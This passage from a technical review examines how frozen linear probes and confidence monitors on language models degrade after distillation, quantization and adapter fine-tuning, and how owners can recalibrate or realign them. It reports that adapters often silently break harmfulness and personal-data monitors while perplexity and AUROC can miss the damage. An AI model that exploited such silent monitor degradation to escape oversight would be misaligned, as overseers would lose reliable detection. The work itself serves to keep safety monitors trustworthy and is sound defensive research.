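In the main study, from October 2026, Tsatsos tested frozen probes directly on distilled models. The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two successors that started from its weights. DeepSeek made one, a reasoning model, by SFT on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. The other was the instruct model from the base model's own developer.

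Tsatsos trained the probes to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using the 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts in XSTest. The safe prompts share alarming words with the unsafe ones, such as "killing" in questions about killing a computer process and killing a person. Each probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the prompt's last eight tokens. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data. The angle in the table is how far the line between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt rotated.

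| Base model | AUROC on base | Distilled: frozen | Distilled: refitted | Distilled: angle | Instruct: frozen | Instruct: refitted | Instruct: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
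| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The harmfulness direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", mostly turned by similar amounts under distillation, so the turn was not specific to harmfulness.

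With only 450 prompts, the test could have missed a modest loss. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.045 to +0.039. Tsatsos warns that the true uncertainty is larger because the test rounds shared most of their training data.

On a second test set, the probes transferred similarly but performed worse overall. The set contained 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, and 655 that are toxic. The base models' probes had an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.84 on it. Moving them to the distilled models changed this by −0.015 to +0.042, and moving them to the instruct models raised it by 0.011 to 0.053. A text-only classifier scored 0.64, so the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest.

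At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The ranking had barely changed, so most of the increase must have come from a shift in the scores. An owner who checked only AUROC would have missed the shift. Testing only ordinary requests, such as for health tips, would not have revealed these false alarms on the base models either, because the probes flagged at most 3% of such requests there.

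### Why the probes lost less than the angle predicts

If the noise were equal in all directions, a frozen probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a refitted probe finds, which is 82% to 86% at the distilled models' angles. Tsatsos calculated the separation between the two classes, in standard deviations, from each AUROC and found that the frozen probes had kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos's explanation is that a probe reads only the part of the hidden state along its weight vector, so changes perpendicular to that vector do not affect its output.

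A frozen probe stays almost as good as a refitted one only if the new part of the direction is also of little use to the refitted probe. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the probe reads only the first. Before the update, the class averages differ by 1 in the first number and 0 in the second. Afterwards they differ by 1 and 0.6, so the direction between them has turned by 31 degrees. If both numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the refitted probe uses the second number to reach a separation of 1.17, and the frozen probe keeps 86% of it, as the cosine predicts. If the second number instead has a standard deviation of 3, it is too noisy to help much, so the refitted probe reaches only 1.02 and the frozen probe keeps 98% of that.

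The loss looks even smaller when measured by AUROC. On the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B, the refitted probe scored 0.923 and the frozen probe scored 0.903, above the 0.89 predicted from the angle alone.

Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models with wide margins of error. The instruct models did not show it consistently. Two kept more separation than the cosine predicts, and two kept less.

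### From harmfulness to wrong answers

These probes detect whether a request is harmful, so their labels stayed valid after distillation. A correctness probe's labels would not, because they depend on the model's answers. Tsatsos also applied the probes only to the prompt. Distilled reasoning models write long chains of reasoning, and a correctness probe often reads the hidden state at the end of that reasoning, which a base model may never have produced. The owner of a correctness probe therefore has to grade the student's own answers and test the frozen probe on them before using it.

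### Students with a different architecture

Tsatsos's study applied each base model's probe to successors with the same architecture and tokenizer. None of the probes came from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1. When a company replaces a large model with a smaller student distilled from it, the existing probe was usually built for the teacher and cannot be used on the student.

The first obstacle to using one model's probe on another is that their hidden states can differ in size. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these numbers and Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, so the dot product between a probe for one and a hidden state from the other is undefined.

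Equal hidden-state width isn't enough to make a probe transferable either. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B both have 5,120 numbers per hidden state, so one model's probe would run on the other and return a score. But the two models learned their weights separately, so the thousandth number in one has no particular relation to the thousandth number in the other. Their layers also don't correspond one to one. Ordinary distillation doesn't align the numbers or the layers, because the student is trained on the teacher's text or output probabilities, not its hidden states.

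Some forms of distillation train the student to copy the teacher's hidden states. The two models must have the same width, or an extra layer must convert one width to the other, like the one Brown and Russell used for their comparison. Kim and colleagues could apply such methods to a student with the teacher's width of 768 but ruled them out for one with a width of 256 and fewer layers. Even a close copy would be approximate, so a teacher's probe would still need testing on the student. If the student wasn't trained to copy the hidden states, the owner has to train a new probe on it or use a method that translates probes between architectures.

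## What quantization and small fine-tunes do to a frozen probe

Quantization rarely harms a frozen probe, but a small fine-tune often does. In a benchmark of 2,520 tests, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of tests after quantization and in 43% to 54% after adapter training. The probes detect properties of a prompt, such as whether it contains personal data, so the results are only indirect evidence about uncertainty monitors. Studies of uncertainty in quantized models have mostly measured token probabilities or fitted new probes.

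### Why rounding hardly moves a probe's score

How far rounding moves a weight depends on the spacing of the grid. In the simple scheme that Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, describes, the weights that feed each output of a layer share one spacing $g$. It depends on the largest of those weights $W_i$ and on the number of bits $n$:

$$g = \frac{\max_i |W_i|}{2^{\,n-1}-1}$$

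If the largest weight is 0.7, four bits give a spacing of 0.1, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Eight bits give a spacing of 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 0.342. A single large weight widens the spacing for its whole group. If the largest weight were 7, the four-bit spacing would be 1 and the weight of 0.34 would become zero. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the rounded values more carefully to limit this error.

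The rounding errors add up as a prompt passes through the layers, so the quantized model produces a hidden state $x + e$ where the original produced $x$. A frozen probe with weights $w$ then gives a score that differs by

$$w \cdot e = \|w\|\,\|e\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the error and the probe's weights. Only the part of the error that lies along those weights changes the score.

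An error that points in a random direction moves the probe's score only slightly. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017. If a hidden state has length 100, the error has length 10 and the probe's weights have length 1, the score typically moves by 0.17. In the earlier worked example, where the two classes were 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1, random movements of that size would lower AUROC by only 0.003.

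The same rounded weights process every prompt, so part of the rounding error may be the same for all prompts, which would shift every score relative to the threshold.

### Why an adapter can do more damage

Developers train an adapter to change the model's behaviour, which quantization is meant to preserve. A rank-16 adapter adds $BAx$ to the output of a weight matrix, and this addition lies in the same 16-dimensional space for every prompt. Its effects on different prompts are therefore more likely than rounding errors to point in similar directions. Later layers mix these changes with the rest of the hidden state, so the total change is not confined to 16 dimensions.

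Suppose an adapter also moves the hidden state by 10 units, but in a direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the probe's weights. The score then moves by 1. In the worked example, that is enough to cause a failure, either a score shift if every score rises or a halved distance between the classes if only the scores of wrong answers fall.

Duan similarly explains the benchmark results by saying that compression preserves the model's function while training moves its representations. This is an interpretation, since the benchmark measured where probes failed but did not test what inside the models caused the failures.

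### A benchmark of frozen probes

The benchmark, published in June 2026, used the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes for four properties of a prompt, froze them and tested them after each of twelve separate updates. Five updates were quantized formats: INT8, NF4, GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8. Three were LoRA adapters, one each for following general instructions, refusing unsafe requests and removing personal data from text, and three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter for safety, trained and run on an NF4 model.

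Each probe read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at layer 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different samples of the training prompts. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five samples would make 2,880 combinations, or test cells, but GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 versions were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520.

Duan set two criteria for damage before the full run. The first was a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05. The second was a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 after the update, which Duan counted as unusable. Every probe in the analysis started with an AUROC of 0.75 or higher.

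| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantized formats, 16 of 840 cells lost 0.05 or more. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantized cells lost that much, compared with more than 35% for each kind of adapter. Quantization had little effect at any layer, while adapters damaged probes at most layers.

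Merging an adapter made almost no difference, and nearly the same cells failed either way. This is expected, because $(W + BA)x$ equals $Wx + BAx$ apart from rounding. Keeping the adapter separate at run time therefore doesn't protect the monitor any better than merging it.

QLoRA had the highest damage rate, although NF4 quantization alone did little harm. Duan concludes that adapting a quantized model is riskier than quantizing it. The QLoRA and LoRA figures are not fully comparable, because the QLoRA figure comes from a safety adapter alone and the LoRA figure averages three adapters with different purposes.

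The 1,680 fine-tuned test cells also provide less evidence than 1,680 independent tests would, because they come from only eight trained adapters, four for each model. The true rate for other adapters could therefore differ by more than the reported margin of about four points for LoRA. In a separate check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

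### Personal data and refusal

The type of monitor mattered almost as much as the type of update. The table combines all twelve updates.

| Monitor | What it separates | Median AUROC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Text with and without personal details | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
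| High stakes | Artificial prompts with high and low stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | Unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, which make up a third of the cells and produced almost none of the large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the underlying counts imply a rate of 82% to 86% for personal data and 8% to 12% for refusal.

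Part of this spread comes from using the same 0.05 cutoff for strong and weak probes. If scores are normally distributed, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of the distance between the classes to drop by 0.05, while the personal-data monitor, which starts at 0.848, has to lose only 19%. The cutoff does not explain the whole difference, because the median changes in the table correspond to losses of about 31% for personal data and 8% for refusal.

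Duan suggests two other reasons. The first is that personal details are a narrow property of the text, which the model may represent along low-variance directions that are easy to disturb. The second is that the privacy adapters trained the model to handle such text differently. The second cannot be the main reason, because in a smaller set of tests on three fine-tunes, the personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each one, whether it targeted privacy or safety.

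Training a behaviour does not always damage the monitor for it. The refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after safety training, but the harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety-style updates and lost only 0.017 after the privacy adapter. The purpose of a fine-tune alone is therefore not enough to judge the risk of damage to a monitor.

A modest fall in AUROC can accompany a larger fall in the share of positive cases a probe catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 5% of negative cases, the median fall in that share was 14 percentage points for the personal-data probes and 9 points for the harmfulness probes. In these measurements, the threshold was adjusted as scores shifted to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. If the owner keeps the old threshold, a shift in scores could make the probes perform even worse.

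### What refitting recovered

As mentioned earlier, Duan refitted probes in 42 test cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the damage was drift. For each cell, the recovery fraction is

$$\frac{\text{refitted} - \text{frozen}}{\text{original} - \text{frozen}}$$

If a probe falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and its replacement reaches 0.898, the recovery fraction is 0.98. The median can be high even if some replacements fail, and 42 cells are a small sample of the 768 that lost 0.05 or more. But Duan also restored the damaged probes in a separate test without new labels, which supports the same conclusion.

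Uncertainty monitors may degrade more than the four monitors in the benchmark. A fine-tune can change which answers are wrong, and therefore the correct labels for an uncertainty monitor, while the labels for the other four stay the same. Correctness probes also often read the response, and the benchmark's probes lost more AUROC on the response than on the prompt. Both models in the benchmark are small by current standards, and nobody has repeated it on a large one.

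### A replication with refusal training

*Relative Representations* (Bakker and Louizos, October 2026) includes a partial replication of Duan's refusal monitor, using the same XSTest prompts and the same six layers. Bakker and Louizos tested Qwen2.5-7B and, in place of Gemma, Qwen2.5-3B. They trained LoRA and QLoRA adapters on 256 or 512 examples, half of them ordinary responses and half short refusals of unsafe requests. Training on 256 examples took only 32 steps.

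The table gives the average change in AUROC for ordinary linear probes, in points, where one point is 0.01.

| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| NF4 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −9.7 | −8.1 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −8.0 | −5.1 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −4.8 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −9.8 | −5.8 |

Fine-tuning again did much more damage than quantization in both models. QLoRA was no worse than LoRA on the same training data, with an average loss of 7.4 points compared with 7.7. The extra damage from QLoRA in Duan's benchmark may therefore come from the choice of adapters.

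Quantization reduced the probe's performance in the smaller model, mostly at one of the six layers. If that layer accounted for all of the loss under NF4, its AUROC fell by about 22 points. A monitor reading that layer would have failed seriously, even though the average loss across layers looks mild. Fine-tuning on more data did not consistently do more damage, so dataset size is a poor guide to risk.

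Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that read the angles between a hidden state and the hidden states of 315 reference prompts. After fine-tuning, probes that combined all six layers lost at most 1.2 points on the 7B model and 4.2 on the 3B model. But single-layer versions lost more than ordinary probes on the 7B model. Combining layers probably explains part of the improvement, so the natural comparison would be an ordinary probe on all six layers.

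### Why the distilled models showed so little damage

These losses seem inconsistent with the distillation results. Tsatsos found that the performance of frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 after distillation or full instruction tuning, which are much heavier updates than a few dozen steps of adapter training. The table compares that study with the two adapter studies.

| | Duan's refusal monitor | Replication | Distillation study |
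|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | XSTest | XSTest | XSTest |
| Model before the update | Instruct | Instruct | Base |
| Update | Quantization and adapters | Refusal adapters | Distillation or instruction tuning |
| Token | Last token of the chat prompt | Last token of the prompt | Last eight averaged, no chat template |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |
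| Change in AUROC | Median of −0.005 | Averages of −0.098 to −0.048 | −0.011 to +0.027 |

The choice of prompts explains part of the apparent conflict. The most stable of Duan's four monitors used XSTest prompts, and its median change lies within the range that Tsatsos found. The benchmark's high overall failure rate comes mainly from the other three monitors, especially the one for personal data.

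The prompts cannot fully explain the difference, because the replication also used XSTest and lost much more. Layer choice may explain some of the rest. For most test rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tsatsos selected a layer between 17 and 19 because it separated the training prompts best. The adapter studies included early layers such as 4 and 8, which an owner might never choose for a monitor. The distillation results therefore come from a better layer than the typical one in the adapter studies.

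Token position is another plausible cause. A chat-formatted prompt normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and training on refusals directly changes what the model does next. Laubrock compared base and post-trained models and found the largest changes where the model forms its answer. Averaging scores over eight tokens also dilutes a change at the last one. If only that token's score moved by 1, the average would move by 0.125.

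No study has separated these causes by testing the same adapters with both kinds of probe. It is also unclear why the replication found so much more damage than Duan did with the same prompts and layers and one of the same models. In three of Duan's fine-tunes, the refusal monitor's median loss was 0.001 to 0.010, but the replication's figures are averages, which can be much higher than medians when a few layers take most of the damage. If one layer in six lost 0.29 and the others lost nothing, the average loss would be about 0.05 and the median zero. That could explain the smaller losses in the replication, but an average loss of 0.081 would require more than one badly damaged layer. The two studies also trained their adapters on different data, and the adapters' effects may vary more than either study could show.

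### What quantization does to token probabilities

Rounding the weights also changes token probabilities, and the changes are easiest to see on answers the model is unsure of. In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to compress models from the BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and LLaMA families to four bits and tested them on six commonsense question sets.

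On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, quantization lowered the average probability of the true answer in all four models with about seven billion weights, from a drop of 0.6 percentage points for OPT to 3.1 for LLaMA. The models' confidence in their wrong answers stayed around 95%, so any monitor that relied on this confidence was already weak before quantization.

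Quantization tended to raise calibration error, though the error fell on some tests. The rise was clearest for LLaMA on HellaSwag, at about a tenth of the original value. Proskurina and colleagues also found that the gap between the original and quantized models was generally smaller for larger models. The models they tested are now old, and they did not measure AUROC, so their results are better evidence of what kind of change to look for than of how large it would be in a current model.

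The probabilities changed most on questions where the original model had low confidence. The softmax function alone would produce some of this pattern. With two possible answers, a small error $\epsilon$ in the gap between their logits changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$p(1-p)\,\epsilon$$

An error of 0.2 in a probe's logit moves a probability of 50% to 55%, but a probability of 99% to only 99.2%. Uncertain answers are also nearest a monitor's threshold and most likely to flip between right and wrong. Anyone who checks a sample of answers after quantization should therefore include plenty of uncertain ones.

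Sampling monitors seem to work fairly well after quantization. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* compared several of them, including semantic entropy, on models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. It reports that AUROC fell slightly at lower precision and that the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. This supports keeping the same type of monitor after quantization, but does not show whether its old threshold still gives the same false-alarm rate.

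### Whether confidence stays equally useful in each subject

A monitor could get better in one subject and worse in another while its overall AUROC stayed stable. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, April 2026) looked for such changes by giving Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about five bits per weight. It measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

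Cacioli scored this confidence in two ways. One was AUROC. The other was the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that compares how well confidence tracks correctness, called meta-d′, with how well the subject performs the task, called d′:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the task performance would lead one to expect.

| Subject | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits |
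|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Arts went from the best of the four subjects to the worst after quantization when ranked by M-ratio, but the subjects' order by AUROC did not change. Their order by meta-d′ was also nearly the same in both formats, so most of the reordering came from dividing meta-d′ by d′. Cacioli therefore recommends AUROC for comparisons across formats.

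The experiment cannot show that quantization caused the reordering. The model sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, so two runs at the same precision would also have given different answers. The M-ratio is also unstable when d′ is low, and d′ was low here. Science had the highest M-ratio of the four subjects in this test, but it had the lowest, at 0.79, in an earlier test at the same five-bit precision with different questions.

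The stable AUROC order is only modest reassurance, because four subjects would keep the same order by chance one time in 24. The fall of 0.039 in geography might matter for a monitor used mainly on geography questions, but with 581 questions it could be noise. A monitor's owner who sets different thresholds for different subjects should check each subject separately, with enough wrong answers in each.

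### Correctness probes on 4-bit models

Quantized models contain a signal that separates true answers from false ones. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026), Aiersilan trained linear probes directly on three NF4 models with seven or eight billion weights. The probes' AUROC was 0.90 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92 to 0.96 on a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, and almost 1 on HaluEval.

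These scores overstate how well the probes would monitor a model's own answers. The benchmarks supplied both the true and the false answers, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only control reached 0.98 on HaluEval. Aiersilan also reported the best layer for each model and dataset, and choosing it on only about 80 test examples raises the score somewhat by chance.

Sampling methods scored close to 0.5 in the same tests, but the test design prevented them from doing better. They measured how much the model's own sampled answers varied, while the labels described an answer supplied by the benchmark. The same sampled answers were paired with both the true and the false version of that answer, so their variation could not distinguish the two.

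The study fitted every probe on the quantized model, so it shows that a new probe can work there, but not whether one fitted on the full-precision model still would. Duan's results make it likely that probes of prompt properties keep working after quantization. None of these quantization studies tested a full-precision model's correctness probe on the quantized version, although the test is straightforward. Because the two versions share a tokenizer, the owner can replay the old answers as described earlier, then test the probe on the quantized model's own answers.

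### Damage that perplexity misses

Developers often accept a quantized model if its perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss, is close to the original's. Perplexity averages over all tokens and reflects the whole model, whereas a probe depends on a few directions at one layer.

In the study of sparse autoencoders, Duan tested whether perplexity reveals changes in individual features. Duan applied an autoencoder trained on the full-precision Gemma 2 2B to activations from that model and from versions quantized to between eight and four bits, all run on the same text. A feature counted as surviving if its activity in the original and quantized models had a correlation above 0.9, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

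| Bits | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At seven bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features no longer met the survival standard. When perplexity was measured using a method that gave the model more context, the six-bit version also improved on the original. A developer who looked only at perplexity could have approved a model in which nearly half the features had changed noticeably.

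The four-bit result looks much worse than the small losses for NF4 in the probe benchmark, but the rounding methods differ. This experiment used one scale for each output of a layer, while NF4 gives each small block of weights its own scale and spaces its 16 values to suit the usual distribution of weights. Few developers would accept a 46% rise in perplexity. A probe also adds up evidence from thousands of numbers, so errors in separate features can partly cancel out.

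Strong features survived much better than weak ones. Duan ranked the features of the original Gemma model by their highest activation. At six bits, 92% of the top quarter survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. A probe that relies on weak features is therefore more likely to be damaged by coarse rounding. Nobody has measured whether the features that signal a wrong answer are strong or weak, so good results for harmfulness probes may not carry over to probes that detect wrong answers.

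## How to repair a monitor after an update

Moving the alarm threshold takes the least effort, and replacing the monitor takes the most. Each repair fixes only some kinds of failure, so the owner should first find out which has occurred: erasure, drift, a score shift or a change in which answers are wrong. Even if the repair needs no labels, the owner needs some graded answers from the new model to check that it worked.

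### Resetting the threshold or rescaling the scores

To reset a threshold, the owner grades a sample of the new model's answers, runs the monitor on the correct ones and picks the value that only 5% of their scores exceed. With 400 correct answers, the true false-alarm rate will usually be within about two percentage points of 5%.

Resetting the threshold fully repairs a score shift. In the earlier worked example, an update that raised every score by 1 increased false alarms from 5% to 26%. Raising the threshold by 1 brings them back to 5%, and the monitor again catches 64% of wrong answers. If the update instead turned the direction by 60 degrees, a new threshold also restores the 5% rate, but the monitor then catches only 26% of wrong answers. An owner who checked only false alarms would miss this drop.

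Some systems need a probability rather than an alarm. A logistic correction converts a probe's score $s$ into one with two numbers fitted on graded answers:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(a s + c)$$

If half the answers in the worked example are wrong, the best values are $a = 2$ and $c = 0$. Raising every score by 1 changes $c$ to −2. The 60-degree turn lowers $a$ to 1, because each unit of score is now weaker evidence of an error. The offset $c$ also depends on how often the model is wrong. If errors fall from half of all answers to a fifth, $c$ falls by 1.39 even though the probe works as before.

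For monitors that read token probabilities, the usual correction is temperature scaling. It divides the logits $z$ by a temperature $\tau$, chosen to minimise the loss on the right answers $y_i$ to labelled questions $x_i$:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau>0}\; -\sum_i \log\, \mathrm{softmax}(z(x_i)/\tau)_{y_i}$$

If an update tripled every logit, a temperature of 3 would undo it exactly.

These corrections change calibration without adding information. A logistic correction with positive $a$ keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. A temperature can reorder questions with three or more options, but it still uses only the model's logits.

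A correction may also fail on questions it was not fitted on. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on one question set and applied them to others. Expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 0.089 higher on the other sets than on the one that supplied the labels. The graded sample used to fit a correction should therefore come from the monitor's real traffic.

### Correcting confidence without labels

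Checking whether a model gives the same answer twice can substitute for labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) sampled two answers to each question and recorded whether the two agreed. One comparison is weak evidence, but the share of agreements among many questions with similar confidence estimates how often the model repeats its answer. They fitted a step function from confidence to that share, after which the monitor needs only one answer per question.

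Across 36 pairings of a reasoning model with a question set, this correction cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069. AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647, so the corrected probabilities were no better at identifying wrong answers. Like semantic entropy, the method cannot detect errors that the model always repeats, so an update that increases such errors would make the corrected confidence too high.

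The base model offers another reference, since base models tend to be better calibrated. The simplest approach runs the same unlabelled questions through both models and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's probabilities $p_n$:

$$\min_{\tau>0}\; \sum_n w_n\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_n \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(z_n/\tau)\bigr)$$

Here every weight $w_n$ is 1. The method goes wrong when the two models assign the highest probability to different answers. Suppose the base model gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 40%, while the post-trained model gives Canberra the higher probability. No temperature can bring Canberra below 50%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes both answers equally likely. Each such question raises the shared temperature, even if post-training taught the model the right answer, and this makes the model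 underconfident.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* solves this with a method called DACA, which uses only questions on which the models agree. On MMLU, DACA reduced the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperatures fitted on MMLU's small labelled validation sets. The base model can come from a different family. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

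Discarding the questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree can waste much of the data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the models disagreed on a median of 28.9% of medical questions and 46.7% of mathematics questions. Calibration was best when they added back about half of these questions at full weight, and the benefit shrank as they approached adding back all of them.

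SupportCal therefore gives partial weight to each question where the base and post-trained models disagree. It divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the base model's probability for its own top answer. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other base models. In the Canberra example, the first ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the ratios in the other models average 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.33.

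| Average ECE, in percentage points | Uncorrected | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, 12 models | 31.9 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Mathematics questions, 7 models | 26.4 | 7.8 | 5.7 |

More than half of SupportCal's average gain over DACA in mathematics came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B. On medical questions, SupportCal beat DACA for all 12 models.

Luo and colleagues also worked out when a finite temperature exists. For each question, take the average of the post-trained model's logits weighted by the base model's probabilities, and subtract their plain average:

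$$m_n = \sum_k p_{n,k}\, z_{n,k} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_{n,k}$$

The best temperature is finite only if $\sum_n w_n m_n$ is positive. The DACA paper says that one question drives the temperature to infinity whenever the base model gives the chosen option a probability below $1/K$, which is true for two options but not always for three. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and −3 and base probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the chosen option's base probability is below $1/3$, but $m_n$ is 0.9, so the best temperature is finite.

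*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that another base-guided method reduced the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU from 10.8% without correction to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA.

Temperature methods suit questions with a fixed list of options. For free text, Tan and colleagues ran the post-trained model's answer through the base model and used the average probability the base model gave the answer's tokens as the confidence. Across three models and five question sets, average ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.164. Temperatures fitted on labels did better, at 0.087, so labels are still useful. For reasoning models, Zollo and colleagues found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated, so base models seem less useful as a reference there.

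### Aligning the new activations with the old ones

Alignment repairs drift by translating the new model's hidden states back into the form that the old probe expects. It needs no labels, but it does need the old model or activations saved from it. The owner runs the same prompts through both models and records the old state $x_i$ and the new state $x'_i$ at the probe's layer, then fits a linear map $A$ by minimising

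$$\sum_i \|A x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

The old probe then reads the translated state:

$$s = w\cdot(Ax') + b = (A^\top w)\cdot x' + b$$

The second form shows that alignment only changes the probe's weights, to $A^\top w$. Fitting $A$ by ordinary least squares gives the weights that best reproduce the old probe's scores from the new activations. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 dimensions, so with fewer than 3,584 prompts, least squares has no unique solution and needs an extra constraint, such as a penalty on large weights.

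Duan tested alignment on 216 combinations of the four monitors with three fine-tunes. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them. Alignment repaired it in all the other 111, including 51 of the 54 combinations for personal data.

Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.69 would pass by reaching 0.71. The actual recoveries were much better. The best aligned personal-data probes had an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and the harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

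Two controls show that the match between prompts mattered. Replacing the fitted map with a random rotation left the probes worse than before the repair, as did fitting a map to shuffled pairs, which matched one prompt's new state with a different prompt's old state. Duan had also prepared more demanding repairs, including full retraining, but never needed them, so the test doesn't show when an owner would need them.

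A map that works for these monitors may not work for a correctness probe, because the probe's labels can change with the model. Suppose the old model answered "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital and the new model answers "Canberra". If the probe reads the model's state before it answers, a perfect map turns the new state back into the old one, so the probe flags the new answer as wrong even though it is right.

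A perfectly aligned monitor of this kind would predict the old model's mistakes, so its AUROC in the worked example would fall to about 0.75, as it does with outdated labels. Better alignment could not fix this, because the monitor's prediction target is wrong.

A probe that reads the finished answer is less affected, because the map then approximates the state the old model would have had while reading the new model's answer. The probe can therefore score "Canberra" itself, but it may still flag facts that only the new model has learned.

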